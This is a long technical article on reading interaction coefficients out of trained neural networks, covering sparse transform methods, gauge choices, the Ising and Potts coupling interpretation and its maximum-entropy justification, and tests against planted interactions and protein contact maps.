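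The test can miss interactions that rarely occur. Any two bits in an AND of ten bits interact only when the other eight are on, which happens in one of 256 random backgrounds. A test with 100 backgrounds has a 68% chance of missing the interaction.

### Searching for a few large terms

If only a few coefficients are large, a method can find them without examining every candidate. Most such methods use products of bits coded as ±1, which for two-valued features is the zero-sum gauge. Many papers call the coefficients of these products Fourier coefficients, and computing all of them is called the Walsh-Hadamard transform.

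Suppose a network's output is a single unknown product, such as $0.5\,s_{12}s_{300}s_{711}$. We can identify the product by running the network on any image, then running it again with each of the 784 pixels flipped in turn. The output changes sign exactly when the flipped pixel is in the product, so 785 runs are enough to identify it among $2^{784}$ possible products.

With several terms, the sign changes are mixed together. A sparse transform separates them by running the network on structured families of inputs, chosen so that many products become indistinguishable and their coefficients add up in one bin. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, the sign changes identify the product it belongs to. Subtracting that term from the other bins may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, which can then be identified in the same way.

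*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. Each bit records whether one word or sentence of a given text is present or masked, so the result explains the model's output for that text only. SPEX chooses the flips with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, which requires far fewer flips than there are inputs and still tolerates some wrong signs. In the main experiments, SPEX used three groupings with 256 bins each and was designed for terms with up to about five inputs. For 784 inputs, these settings require 39,168 runs, about an eighth of the number needed to cover all pairs with a single background.

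The next table gives some of the results. Its last two columns show the share of variance each method explained when the researchers masked random parts of the text.

| Task | Length of text | Runs | Average number of terms found | SPEX | Best method without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | 16–31 words | 21,504 | 209 | 97% | 75% |
| Rating film reviews | 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 100 | 76% | 62% |
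| Rating film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 43,008 | 82 | 71% | 59% |
| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 73 | 63% | 53% |
| Questions on one passage | 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 36 | 55% | 48% |

Fewer than a hundred terms can thus explain most of the variation for a long review, but they leave much unexplained, especially for the questions. The method can fail if no small set of terms dominates, because most bins then contain several coefficients of similar size. That could easily happen in a digit classifier whose hidden units each combine hundreds of pixels.

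*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold for the same accuracy. The method masks the text at random, fits a large set of small decision trees to the language model's outputs, and reads the coefficients off the trees. This last step is exact and needs no further runs of the language model. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. For a text with 100 parts, the paper's experiments would use about 1,300 to 5,300 runs.

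The saving depends on a second assumption, that the subsets of a large interaction also have large coefficients. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subsets obtained by removing one input from a large term did. Decision trees exploit this pattern because they grow one split at a time. If two inputs matter only in combination, neither looks useful as a first split, so the trees can miss the interaction. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method performs worse on functions that have a few large interactions but lack this pattern.

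*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) also uses boosted trees to choose interactions, but then estimates their coefficients by regression on the original model's outputs. It keeps only terms with an odd number of features, since the others don't affect Shapley values.

### One search for all inputs

For a classifier with categorical inputs, a single search can cover the whole function. In *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) recover one list of terms per model, then use a closed formula to compute Shapley values for any number of inputs. They tested this on neural networks with three hidden layers of 300 units and on sets of decision trees, with 13 to 236 input bits. Once the list was available, computing the Shapley values was 10 to 10,000 times faster than with a standard sampling method. Keeping more terms made the results more accurate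 but slower to compute. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* also searches once and reuses the result, for models of DNA repair, guide RNAs and proteins.

One-hot encoding causes a problem here, because Gorji and colleagues measured the accuracy of the recovered function on random bit vectors, nearly all of which are invalid one-hot inputs. The GB1 protein data, for example, use 80 bits for four positions, and the chance that 80 random bits encode a protein sequence is about one in $10^{19}$. This did no harm for GB1 because the model was a set of decision trees, whose terms the search can recover exactly. But for a neural network with one-hot inputs, a good score on random vectors is weak evidence of accuracy on valid inputs, and the search may use many of its terms to fit behaviour on invalid ones. Ferrere and colleagues' greedy selection avoids invalid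 inputs, but it chooses functions by their order and by which inputs occur, and ignores the size of their coefficients.

### Sparse in one gauge, dense in another

As the AND and parity functions showed, a short list of coefficients in one gauge can become a very long one in another, which matters for any method that relies on sparsity. Let $F(T)$ be the coefficient of the product of $(1-2x_i)$ over all bits in the set $T$. Multiplying out these products gives the zero-vector coefficients,

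$$a(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S} F(T).$$

A single ±1 product of $k$ bits therefore contributes to $2^k$ zero-vector coefficients, one for each subset of its bits. A product of five bits contributes to 32, so a hundred products of at most five bits each produce at most 3,200 coefficients, but a single product of 20 bits contributes to more than a million. Conversely, a search in the zero-sum gauge can miss an AND of many bits, because its single product splits into many equally small terms.

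For functions of that kind, *Learning to Understand*, by Kang and colleagues, develops a sparse Möbius transform that searches for the zero-vector coefficients directly. If $K$ of them are nonzero and each involves at most $t$ of the $n$ inputs, the number of runs is proportional to $Kt\log n$. In several examples, the terms it found were up to twice as faithful to the model as the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf values, which score inputs one at a time.

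This guarantee assumes an idealised setting, and *SPEX* reports that the algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise. This noise exists even when the network's outputs are perfectly reproducible, because the many small coefficients that the search ignores still affect every output. These disturbances can accumulate in a high-order Möbius coefficient, as rounding errors do. In the ±1 coding, small changes in the outputs produce only small changes in the coefficients, so SPEX searches in that coding and converts the result afterwards with the formula above.

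With more categories, changing the gauge shrinks a large coefficient less. Suppose that in the zero-vector expansion only one pair of amino acids at two positions has a nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. In the zero-sum gauge all 400 entries of the pair's table are nonzero, but the original one is 0.90, while 38 others are −0.0475 and the remaining 361 are 0.0025. With two-valued features, the same conversion gives four entries of magnitude 0.25. For amino acids, a list of the largest coefficients can therefore still reveal the important pair after the conversion.

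## What it means to call a coefficient a coupling

In physics, a coupling measures how strongly parts of a system influence each other. Zamuner and De Los Rios gave two arguments for calling a classifier's coefficients couplings. The first treats the logits as energies, which holds as long as one compares classes with each other. The second is that training ties every coefficient to a correlation in the data, but this argument fails for networks with a hidden layer.

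### Logits as energies

The Ising model describes a magnet as a collection of spins that each point up ($s_i = 1$) or down ($s_i = -1$). Its energy is

$$E(\mathbf s) = -\sum_i s_i\Bigl(h_i + \sum_{j>i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Bigr),$$

and an arrangement $\mathbf s$ has probability $e^{-E(\mathbf s)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The field $h_i$ favours one direction for a single spin. The coupling $J_{ij}$ favours equal directions for two spins if it is positive and opposite directions if it is negative. The Potts model allows each particle more than two states, so it has a separate coupling $J_{ij}(a,b)$ for every pair of states. Cocco and colleagues describe its use for families of related proteins, where the particles are positions and the states are amino acids.

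A softmax classifier has a similar form. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, define the joint energy of an input and a class as minus the logit. Zamuner and De Los Rios adopt this definition and insert their expansion:

$$E(\mathbf x, c) = -l_c(\mathbf x) = -W_c - \sum_{i,\alpha} W_{i,c}^{\alpha} x_i^{\alpha} - \sum_{i<j}\sum_{\alpha,\beta} W_{ij,c}^{\alpha\beta} x_i^{\alpha}x_j^{\beta} - \cdots$$

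The class is now one more particle, and $W_c$ is its field. A first-order coefficient couples one feature value to one class. A second-order coefficient couples two feature values to one class, so it is a three-body interaction. In the toy unit from the first section, for example, the coefficient of −0.56 for the pair GA raises the joint energy when both letters are present.

Every term in this energy includes the class. A full Potts model of inputs and classes would also have terms for the inputs alone, which determine how common each input is. Training a classifier does not determine these terms, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits leaves its class probabilities unchanged. Such a shift does change the joint energy, so adding 5 to all ten logits of every image with a white corner pixel makes those images $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable relative to the others under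 the joint model. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) likewise notes that one can add any energy term for the input alone.

Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom to also train the network to assign high probability to real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their model classified 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a similar ordinary classifier, and could also generate new images. Training an ordinary classifier, however, constrains only the energy differences between classes for the same input. A coupling therefore describes how a feature favours one class over another, not how common the feature is.

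The energy reading is most natural for the protein networks of Zamuner and De Los Rios, each of which predicts the amino acid at one position from all the others. The class is then an amino acid in the same protein, so a first-order coefficient links two positions, as in a Potts model. A Potts model has a single coupling between positions 5 and 9, but the classifiers for those positions each produce their own estimate of it. Cocco and colleagues report that such estimates differ when data are limited and that researchers usually average them. With unlimited data drawn from a pairwise Potts model, linear classifiers trained to predict each position from the others recover the correct couplings.

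### One score for a feature or a pair

With 20 amino acids, a pair of positions has 400 coefficients per class. To make these manageable, Zamuner and De Los Rios add up their squares:

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_\alpha \left(W_{i,c}^\alpha\right)^2, \qquad S_{ij,c} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(W_{ij,c}^{\alpha\beta}\right)^2 .$$

Cocco and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the same sum and gives the same ranking. The score depends on the gauge, so both groups compute it in the zero-sum gauge.

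A score shows that a feature matters, but not which categories matter or in which direction. Suppose the coefficients for A, C, G and T at a DNA position are −0.3, −0.3, 0.9 and −0.3. The score is 1.08, and G favours the class. Reversing all four signs gives the same score, but G then counts against the class. Coefficients of 0.52 for A and G and −0.52 for C and T also give 1.08, although all four letters then have coefficients of the same size.

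In the digit classifier, Zamuner and De Los Rios interpret the highest-scoring pixel pairs for the digit 0 as showing that the white ring and the black centre are anticorrelated. But a pair has the same score whether its coefficient favours equal or opposite colours. The average images on which they drew the pairs do show a white ring and a black centre, but only the signs of the coefficients could confirm that the network uses this contrast.

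Scores of different orders are also not directly comparable. If all inputs are equally likely, the contribution to the variance of the logit is the score divided by the number of categories for a single feature, or by the number of category combinations for a pair. A DNA pair with a score of 1.08 therefore contributes a quarter as much variance as a single position with the same score.

Some protein positions have fairly high scores with almost every other position. To correct for this, Cocco and colleagues describe multiplying the total scores of the two positions in each pair, dividing by the total of all scores, and subtracting the result from the pair's score. The correction improves predictions of which positions touch in the folded protein.

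### The maximum-entropy argument

The energy reading describes a trained network regardless of what it learned. The second argument would also explain each coefficient by a particular correlation in the training data. It rests on the principle of maximum entropy, under which one chooses the most even probability distribution that agrees with the known facts.

*A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) uses the example of translating the English word "in" into French. If we know only that a translator always picks one of five phrases, the most even distribution gives each a probability of 1/5. If we also know that the translator picks *dans* or *à* half the time, those two get 1/4 each and the other three get 1/6.

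For more complicated facts, one introduces a number called a Lagrange multiplier for each required average. The resulting probabilities are exponentials of a weighted sum whose weights are the multipliers. The Ising model arises in this way. *Faster solutions of the inverse pairwise Ising problem* (2007) explains that it is the most even distribution with given averages for single spins and for products of two spins.

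To apply this to a classifier, let $y_c$ be 1 if a training example belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_c$ be the predicted probability. Angle brackets denote averages over the training examples. If $L$ is the average cross-entropy, the usual training error for classifiers, its derivative with respect to a first-order coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{i,c}^{\alpha}} = \langle p_c\, x_i^\alpha\rangle - \langle y_c\, x_i^\alpha\rangle .$$

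Zamuner and De Los Rios argue that this is zero once training has converged, and that the same holds at every order. The network would then reproduce all the correlations between inputs and classes in the training set, and each coefficient would be the Lagrange multiplier for one of those correlations.

The argument is correct for softmax regression, in which the logits are weighted sums of a chosen list of terms, such as all single features and pairs. Training adjusts every coefficient directly, so the loss has zero derivative with respect to each one at its minimum. Suppose 40 training sequences have a G in position 1, and 30 of these belong to the class. After training, the predicted probabilities for the 40 sequences add up to 30. Berger and colleagues show that the model in this family with the highest likelihood also has the highest entropy among all models that match the chosen averages.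 This entropy is that of the class given the input, averaged over the training inputs, so the result doesn't require a model of how common each input is.

Even then, the multipliers can be infinite. If all 40 sequences belonged to the class, the coefficient for G could grow without limit as the predictions approached 100%. Cocco and colleagues give a similar example for Potts models of proteins. If two amino acids each occur independently in 1% of sequences, they should occur together in one sequence in 10,000. A smaller data set will often not contain the pair, and the fitted coupling then becomes infinitely negative even though the amino acids don't interact.

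### Zero gradients for weights and for coefficients

Training a network with a hidden layer adjusts its weights, and the coefficients change only as a result. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a weight $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{c,S} \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{S,c}}\,\frac{\partial W_{S,c}}{\partial\theta},$$

where $S$ runs over all the terms of the expansion. At convergence this sum is zero for every weight, but its parts can cancel.

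A network with one squaring unit shows how a correlation can remain unmatched. Let the logit of class 1 relative to class 2 be $a + v(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2$, and suppose that the training data contain three inputs equally often:

| Input ($x_1x_2$) | Share of class 1 in the data | Prediction after training |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% |
| 01 | 25% | 37.5% |

The first bit should raise the logit and the second should lower it, but their coefficients are $vw_1^2$ and $vw_2^2$, which can't have opposite signs. One of the two best fits sets $w_2 = 0$ and gives the predictions in the table. The derivatives with respect to $a$, $v$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are all zero there, yet the network predicts 37.5% instead of 25% when the second bit is on. The derivative with respect to that bit's coefficient is not zero, so the coefficient is not a multiplier that enforces the correlation.

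*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) separates this kind of problem into two steps, from weights to a function and from the function to the training error. The functions that a network can represent form a family with at most as many dimensions as the network has weights and biases. The digit network has 636,010 of these, while its expansion up to second order has about 3.1 million coefficients, so the coefficients can't all vary independently. Training can also stop at a point known there as a spurious critical point, where the derivatives for the weights are zero although a nearby function in the same family would have a lower error. For example, when the weights and hidden biases of a tanh network are all zero, only its output biases can have nonzero derivatives, whatever the data.

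Counting coefficients alone doesn't settle whether the network matches the correlations, because all the correlations come from the same 50,000 training images. A network that predicted every training label with certainty would match every correlation. Conversely, a network that matched the correlations of every order would have to predict each training image's label with certainty, except where identical images have different labels. The digit network classified only 94.8% of its training images correctly, so it can't have matched all the correlations. Matching only the first two orders would probably also require a nearly perfect fit, since these orders impose 307,721 conditions per class on the predictions for 50,000 images.

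What training without a weight penalty does match is the correlation between each class and each hidden unit. The logits are weighted sums of the hidden units' outputs $h_k$, so at convergence

$$\langle p_c h_k\rangle = \langle y_c h_k\rangle .$$

The last layer is therefore a maximum-entropy model of the hidden units, not of the inputs. *Understanding Deep Learning Generalization by Maximum Entropy* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2017) derives two conditions under which the layer is also a maximum-entropy model of the original data. The hidden units must contain everything that the input reveals about the class, and they must be independent of each other within each class. The paper argues that deep networks approximate these conditions. But hidden units connected to overlapping groups of pixels are generally correlated, even among images of the same digit.

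The networks of Zamuner and De Los Rios didn't match even the hidden-unit correlations exactly, because training included a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squared weights, the two sides of the last equation differ by $0.02\,|v_{c,k}|$. For a weight of 0.5 the difference is 0.01, which is substantial because $\langle y_c h_k\rangle$ can't be much larger than 0.1 when each digit makes up about a tenth of the images.

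In softmax regression, a penalty relaxes the requirement that the model match the observed averages exactly. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) shows this for the closely related problem of estimating a distribution, where penalizing the squared multipliers replaces exact matching with a penalty on deviations from those averages. But in a network with a hidden layer, the penalty applies to the weights, not the coefficients, so this result doesn't make the argument valid there.

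A weaker version can still hold for large networks. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) uses the fact that if a predictor's errors have an average product of $\beta$ with some test function between −1 and 1, then adding $\beta$ times that function to the predictions lowers the mean squared error by at least $\beta^2$. The test function could be a product of input bits, which a few extra hidden units can compute. A network that is already nearly as good as any slightly larger one must therefore approximately match the labels' correlations with such products. But this requires training to find a nearly optimal network, and it guarantees little about rare combinations. For a combination found in one of 1,000 inputs, $\beta$ is at most 0.001, and correcting even a complete failure on those inputs might lower the mean squared error by only about 0.001.

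### Couplings, dependences and causes

Since the maximum-entropy argument fails, a large coefficient in a trained network doesn't by itself show that the data contain a corresponding dependence, let alone that one thing influences another in the world.

We need only the model's outputs to make a claim about the model. Once we choose a gauge and a class for comparison, we can compute the coefficient from forward passes or the closed formulas, without using the data.

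Supporting a claim about the data requires an estimate from the data. Beentjes and Khamseh define interactions without a model, as alternating sums of logarithms of observed probabilities. For two bits and a two-valued class, this takes eight probabilities, one for each combination, with all other features held at their reference values. Few data sets contain enough cases with those reference values. If the variables directly influence only a few others, holding those few fixed is enough, but one must first identify them. With more than two categories, the result also depends on which categories are compared.

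Two variables can be correlated without being coupled, because correlations spread through chains of couplings. In an Ising model of three spins in a row, with couplings of 1 between neighbours and no fields, neighbouring spins have a correlation of 0.76. The two end spins have a correlation of 0.58, although the coupling between them is zero. Cocco and colleagues point out that protein data also contain correlations unrelated to how the protein works, because related species inherited similar sequences from a common ancestor. Researchers reduce this effect by giving less weight to sequences that closely resemble many others. Cocco and colleagues also caution that there is no "true" Potts model of a protein family to recover, since evolution doesn't produce sequences by sampling from one.

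Even a coupling that describes the data correctly may not reflect direct influence. In *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, Bulso and Roudi (2021) study networks whose visible variables are linked only to hidden units. If two visible bits share a hidden unit, the distribution of the visible bits generally contains a coupling between them. For a hidden unit that is either on or off, with a weight of 2 to each bit and a threshold of 2, their formula gives a coupling of 0.87. In a protein, an unobserved molecule that binds to several positions could act as the hidden unit, a possibility that Zamuner and De Los Rios mention for their three-body couplings.

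A causal claim therefore needs evidence about what happens when something changes. The coefficients are symmetric, so they don't show the direction of causation. In the digit data, the writer's choice of digit determines the pixels, yet the classifier's couplings would be the same if the pixels determined the digit. Beentjes and Khamseh write that the direction can come from expert knowledge, experiments that perturb the system, or causal discovery algorithms. One also has to account for common causes. If doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, a classifier may couple the drug to death even if the drug saves lives. Comparing treated and untreated patients with equally severe illness removes this distortion, provided that severity is the only common cause and the data record it.

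The GB1 binding measurements come much closer to supporting causal claims, because the experimenters made the protein variants. A pair coefficient fitted to those data estimates how one substitution changes the effect of another in that experiment, whereas the same coefficient in a classifier trained on natural sequences is at most a reason to do the experiment.

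## Couplings checked against known interactions and protein structures

One way to check couplings is to train a network on data generated from chosen interactions and compare its couplings with those interactions. Networks recovered a few strong interactions well but did worse when every pair interacted. Proteins allow a partial check on real data, because amino acids that influence each other usually touch in the folded molecule, and many folded structures are known from experiments. Pair couplings agree well with these contacts. Couplings among three amino acids are harder to check, and the 2021 paper gives only weak evidence for them.

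### Planting interactions and recovering them

Decelle and colleagues ran their test on a restricted Boltzmann machine. This network has a visible layer, which holds the data, and a hidden layer of units that are either on or off. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer don't connect to each other. Summing over the states of the hidden units gives the logarithm of the probability of a configuration $\mathbf v$:

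$$\ln p(\mathbf v) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i^{v_i} + \sum_a \ln\left(1 + e^{\,c_a + \sum_i w_{ia}^{v_i}}\right).$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the biases of the visible and hidden units, and $w$ are the weights between them. The last sum has the same form as the logit of a classifier with soft-plus hidden units, so its couplings have the same formulas. As Cossu and colleagues explain, training adjusts the weight between a visible and a hidden unit to reduce the difference between how often they are on together in the data and in samples from the network.

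The data came from the simulated chain of 51 three-state particles mentioned earlier, with its ends joined to form a ring. Each particle is a spin with the value −1, 0 or 1. The coupling of 0.2 between neighbouring spins contributed as follows to the log-probability:

| | Neighbour −1 | Neighbour 0 | Neighbour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spin −1** | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Spin 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Spin 1** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

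The planted triples joined spins 17 places apart, with couplings of the same strength. Only 51 of the 1,275 pairs and 17 of the 20,825 triples had a coupling.

Decelle and colleagues trained a network with 250 hidden units on 100,000 configurations and computed its couplings with their Gaussian approximation. In the zero-sum gauge, the planted pairs and triples each had an average coupling close to 0.2, and the other pairs and triples averaged near zero. The typical error for a pair coupling was less than a twentieth of the planted value. When the researchers doubled and tripled the strength of the triples, the recovered triple couplings rose to match, and the recovered pair couplings stayed the same.

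They also computed the couplings of the same kind of network in the reference gauge, with the all-zero configuration as the reference. The true couplings are identical in both gauges, because every row and column of the table sums to zero and every entry that involves a spin of 0 is zero. But the reference gauge gave the right pattern only after averaging over the spin values, and the individual entries were wrong. This is probably because the 100,000 training samples contained nothing close to the all-zero configuration, which is one of about $2\times10^{24}$. The zero-sum gauge averages over random configurations, which the training data closely resembled because the couplings were so weak. This made the test easy for the zero-sum gauge compared with real protein sequences, which are far from random.

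Feinauer and Lucibello (2020) set a harder problem in *Reconstruction of Pairwise Interactions Using Energy-Based Models*. Their largest systems had 64 two-valued spins, with couplings of random strength between all 2,016 pairs and interactions among 64 triples. One model they tested, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 tanh units, assigned an energy to each configuration. They trained it on 50,000 configurations to predict each spin from the others, much as Zamuner and De Los Rios trained their protein networks to predict amino acids. They then estimated its pair couplings by averaging across a million random configurations.

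This network recovered the pair couplings poorly, mainly because it had not learned the right function. Hidden layers of up to 16,384 units nearly solved this problem for 16 spins, but not for 64. Estimating the couplings from a sample explains little of the error. If pairs and triples contribute equally to the variance of the energy, a million configurations give a sampling error of about 6% of a typical coupling.

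Feinauer and Lucibello got much better results by adding explicit pair terms to the energy and letting the network learn the rest. This hybrid recovered the pair couplings and the strongest triple couplings well, but underestimated some weaker triple couplings. It gave couplings close to zero for 64 triples that did not interact. The improvement was smaller when the planted interactions involved up to ten spins.

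An exact expansion gives a network's couplings correctly even when the network has learned the wrong ones. The ring was probably easier because it had only 68 interactions to find and twice as many training samples, although the two groups also used different networks.

### From correlated positions to contacts

Direct coupling analysis (DCA) is used to find interactions in a family of related proteins. Its input is an alignment, a table with one sequence per row in which corresponding positions share a column. If a mutation weakens a contact between two amino acids, a second mutation at the other position can restore it, so the two columns tend to vary together. But correlations also spread along chains of couplings, and *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments* (Burger and van Nimwegen, 2010) found that contacts very commonly form such chains through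 a protein. *Model-Free Inference for Characterizing Protein Mutations through a Coevolutionary Lens* (2026) points out that simple measures of correlation can therefore produce false positives. DCA instead fits a Potts model and predicts that the pairs with the highest coupling scores touch.

According to *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models* (2026), these predictions have been accurate enough to work out protein structures without a template structure, for families with enough known sequences. A common version, plmDCA, fits a linear classifier for each position that predicts its amino acid from the amino acids at all other positions. Zamuner and De Los Rios replaced these classifiers with small neural networks to also look for interactions among three amino acids.

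### The RAS experiment

RAS is a protein involved in cell growth, and mutations in its genes can lead to cancer. Zamuner and De Los Rios downloaded an alignment of 78,021 sequences from its family and kept the 57,947 with at most 10% gaps. To account for related sequences, they weighted each sequence by the reciprocal of the number of sequences that share more than 80% of its amino acids.

A separate network predicts the amino acid at each position. Each network has 32 squaring units, so its expansion ends at the second order and the gauge can be fixed exactly. Because the predicted position counts as one of the interacting positions, first-order coefficients describe pairs of positions and second-order coefficients describe triples.

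Zamuner and De Los Rios plotted the 322 highest-scoring pairs on a map of distances in an experimental structure, 5vcu. They left out pairs fewer than five positions apart, which are close in any protein. Most of the remaining pairs were close together in the structure. They judged this from the plot and did not report what percentage were in contact, but the agreement is clearly better than chance. In ubiquitin, another small protein, only about 5% of pairs at least 12 positions apart touch (111 of 2,080). The top 320 pairs from plmDCA gave similar results, so the networks did not noticeably improve on the linear classifiers for pairs.

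The networks also ranked triples of amino acids. The ten strongest triples involve 14 different amino acids, several of which appear in more than one triple. One of them, the lysine K116, touches GDP, the nucleotide bound to the protein in this structure. Thirteen of the 14 lie in the allosteric lobe, the half of the protein that contains sites that interact with other molecules. The other, the phenylalanine F82, is in the effector lobe. Zamuner and De Los Rios concluded that three-body interactions, whether through direct contact or a bound molecule, play a role in the evolution of these proteins.

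The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the paper gives no chance baseline. If one in ten amino acids touched the nucleotide, 14 chosen at random would include at least one 77% of the time, so K116 alone is weak evidence. The clustering in one lobe is more striking, because if each lobe held half the positions, 14 chosen independently would include at least 13 from the same lobe only about once in 500 tries. But the choices are not independent, since the triples share amino acids and a single strongly interacting group could account for several triples. A better test would compare the observed triples with random ones that share amino acids to the same extent.

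The squaring units could also produce triples that do not exist in the data. A unit with weights on two input positions always creates an interaction between them, unless a second unit cancels it. A large bias makes the interaction small relative to the single-position effects but does not remove it. One could measure these artificial triples by generating sequences from a pairwise Potts model, training the same networks on them and looking at the strongest triples. The true model would have no triples, so a triple found in real data would need a higher score than these to count as evidence.

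The networks' accuracy provides only limited support for the couplings. At most positions, the first order alone predicted the amino acid almost as well as the full network, although the second order helped significantly at several. Zamuner and De Los Rios trained on the whole alignment, as users of plmDCA usually do, so they had no unseen sequences on which to check whether the second-order terms captured a real pattern or merely fitted the training data. The folded structure provides an independent test of the pairs. A fair test of the triples would hold out whole groups of related sequences and measure how much the triples improve predictions on them.

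### A second protein family

Decelle and colleagues repeated the contact test on PF00072, a family of bacterial signalling proteins that they also used to time their method. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on 60% of the 49,527 sequences and kept the rest for testing. They compared its pair couplings with those from plmDCA and *adabmDCA 2.0* (2025), a software package that also fits a pairwise Potts model. They counted a pair of amino acids as a contact if the two were more than five positions apart in the sequence and less than 7.5 ångströms apart in the structure.

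The 50 highest-scoring pairs from each of the three methods were all contacts. Over the longer list, the restricted Boltzmann machine ranked pairs better than the other two methods by two standard measures. Its margin over plmDCA may be small, since an appendix to the same paper describes the two as comparable. The comparison covers only one family, so it does not show how often the advantage would appear in others.

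The predictions used only pair couplings, but the network overtook the other methods only once it had begun to learn three-body interactions. Plausibly, a purely pairwise model distorts its pair couplings to make up for the three-body interactions it cannot represent. In Feinauer and Lucibello's simulations, the pairwise model's errors grew as the planted three-body interactions became stronger. The timing does not prove that the same thing happened with the proteins, because the network was learning other things during the same period.

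Separate evidence suggests that the network learned real three-way patterns. Decelle and colleagues used the network to generate artificial sequences and measured how strongly the amino acids at three positions varied together, beyond what single positions and pairs explain. Across many triples, these values correlated at 0.80 with those in the training data, compared with 0.62 for sequences from adabmDCA. Real sequences held out from training reached 0.85, so the network came close to the best one could expect. This supports the presence of three-way patterns in the family but does not confirm that any particular triple coupling corresponds to a physical interaction.

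The contact predictions became much worse when the researchers computed the trained network's couplings in the reference gauge, and the strongest couplings no longer matched contacts. The reference sequence had the same symbol at every position, which looks nothing like a real protein. A natural sequence may be a much better reference, and the standard method for reading couplings from protein language models uses one.

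### Couplings from protein language models

Protein language models learn from large collections of sequences from many different families by predicting hidden amino acids. They need no alignment for the protein of interest. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* introduced a way to extract couplings from one such model, ESM-2, without training it on any structures. The method replaces the amino acid at position $i$ of a sequence $\mathbf x$ with each possible amino acid $\alpha$ and records how the logit for amino acid $\beta$ at position $j$ changes:

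$$J_{ij}^{\alpha\beta} = l_j^{\beta}(\mathbf x \text{ with } x_i = \alpha) - l_j^{\beta}(\mathbf x).$$

The result is called the categorical Jacobian. Its entries are the expansion's first-order coefficients in the reference gauge, with the natural sequence as the reference. Computing them for ubiquitin, which has 76 positions, takes at most 1,520 runs plus one for the original sequence. The method then scores each pair of positions as in DCA. These couplings describe the network's behaviour around one sequence and could differ for a related protein, whereas the couplings of a Potts model hold for a whole family.

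The contacts can be very accurate. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on ubiquitin. They took half as many top predictions as the protein has positions, and 73.7% of ESM-2's were real contacts. On the same candidate pairs, the share was 31.6% for a simple Potts model that estimates its couplings by inverting a correlation matrix. A Potts model fitted in the same way as plmDCA reached 51.5% in a separate test on ubiquitin, so ESM-2's lead over the better classical method is probably smaller.

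Larger models tend to do better. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds consistently higher precision with the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 than with the 8-million-parameter version. The categorical Jacobian works less well on RNA. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that it is noisy there and proposes an alternative with a clearer signal. The paper also finds signs that some models had memorised the data commonly used to test them.

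High accuracy does not show how a model finds the contacts. To investigate this, Batra and Keluskar renamed the amino acids consistently throughout each protein family, for example by turning every alanine into a tryptophan and every tryptophan into a lysine. This changes none of the correlations between positions, only the letters that carry them. A Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment therefore predicts exactly the same contacts, which Batra and Keluskar proved for two common ways of fitting it. They then measured what fraction of each language model's original top contacts survived:

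| Model | All letters renamed at random | Letters renamed within groups of similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 1.5% | 65.5% |
| MSA Transformer | 14.7% | 53.6% |
| AMPLIFY | 5.6% | 41.4% |
| Potts model | 100% | 100% |

On ubiquitin, random renaming cut the precision of ESM-2 from 73.7% to 5.3%, about the same as guessing. Increasing the size of ESM-2 from 8 million to 3 billion parameters did not help. Renaming within groups changed only 15 of the 20 letters, but a control experiment suggests that the number of changes was not decisive. In the protein cytochrome c, this renaming changed 76 of the 104 positions and preserved 70% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved about 1%. The protection varied between proteins, and in protein G, renaming within groups preserved only 7% of the contacts.

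Batra and Keluskar rightly conclude that the accuracy of these models does not prove that they compute contacts from correlated mutations. But the test does not rule out that the models learned such correlations during training. A model that stored the couplings of many families and recognised each family by its usual amino acids would also fail on renamed sequences. The Potts model has an advantage because the researchers refitted it after the renaming but did not retrain the language models. The researchers partly addressed this by including MSA Transformer, which reads a whole alignment at once and could in principle use the correlations in the renamed sequences. But it too had learned only from natural proteins, and Batra and Keluskar acknowledge that a model trained on renamed sequences might pass.

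The RAS networks of Zamuner and De Los Rios should pass this test if one retrains them on the renamed alignment. They treat all amino acids alike before training and learn from a single family, so the couplings from the original and renamed alignments would differ only because of the random starting weights. Unlike a language model's couplings, theirs can come only from patterns in that family's alignment.

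## How much of a trained model the low orders capture

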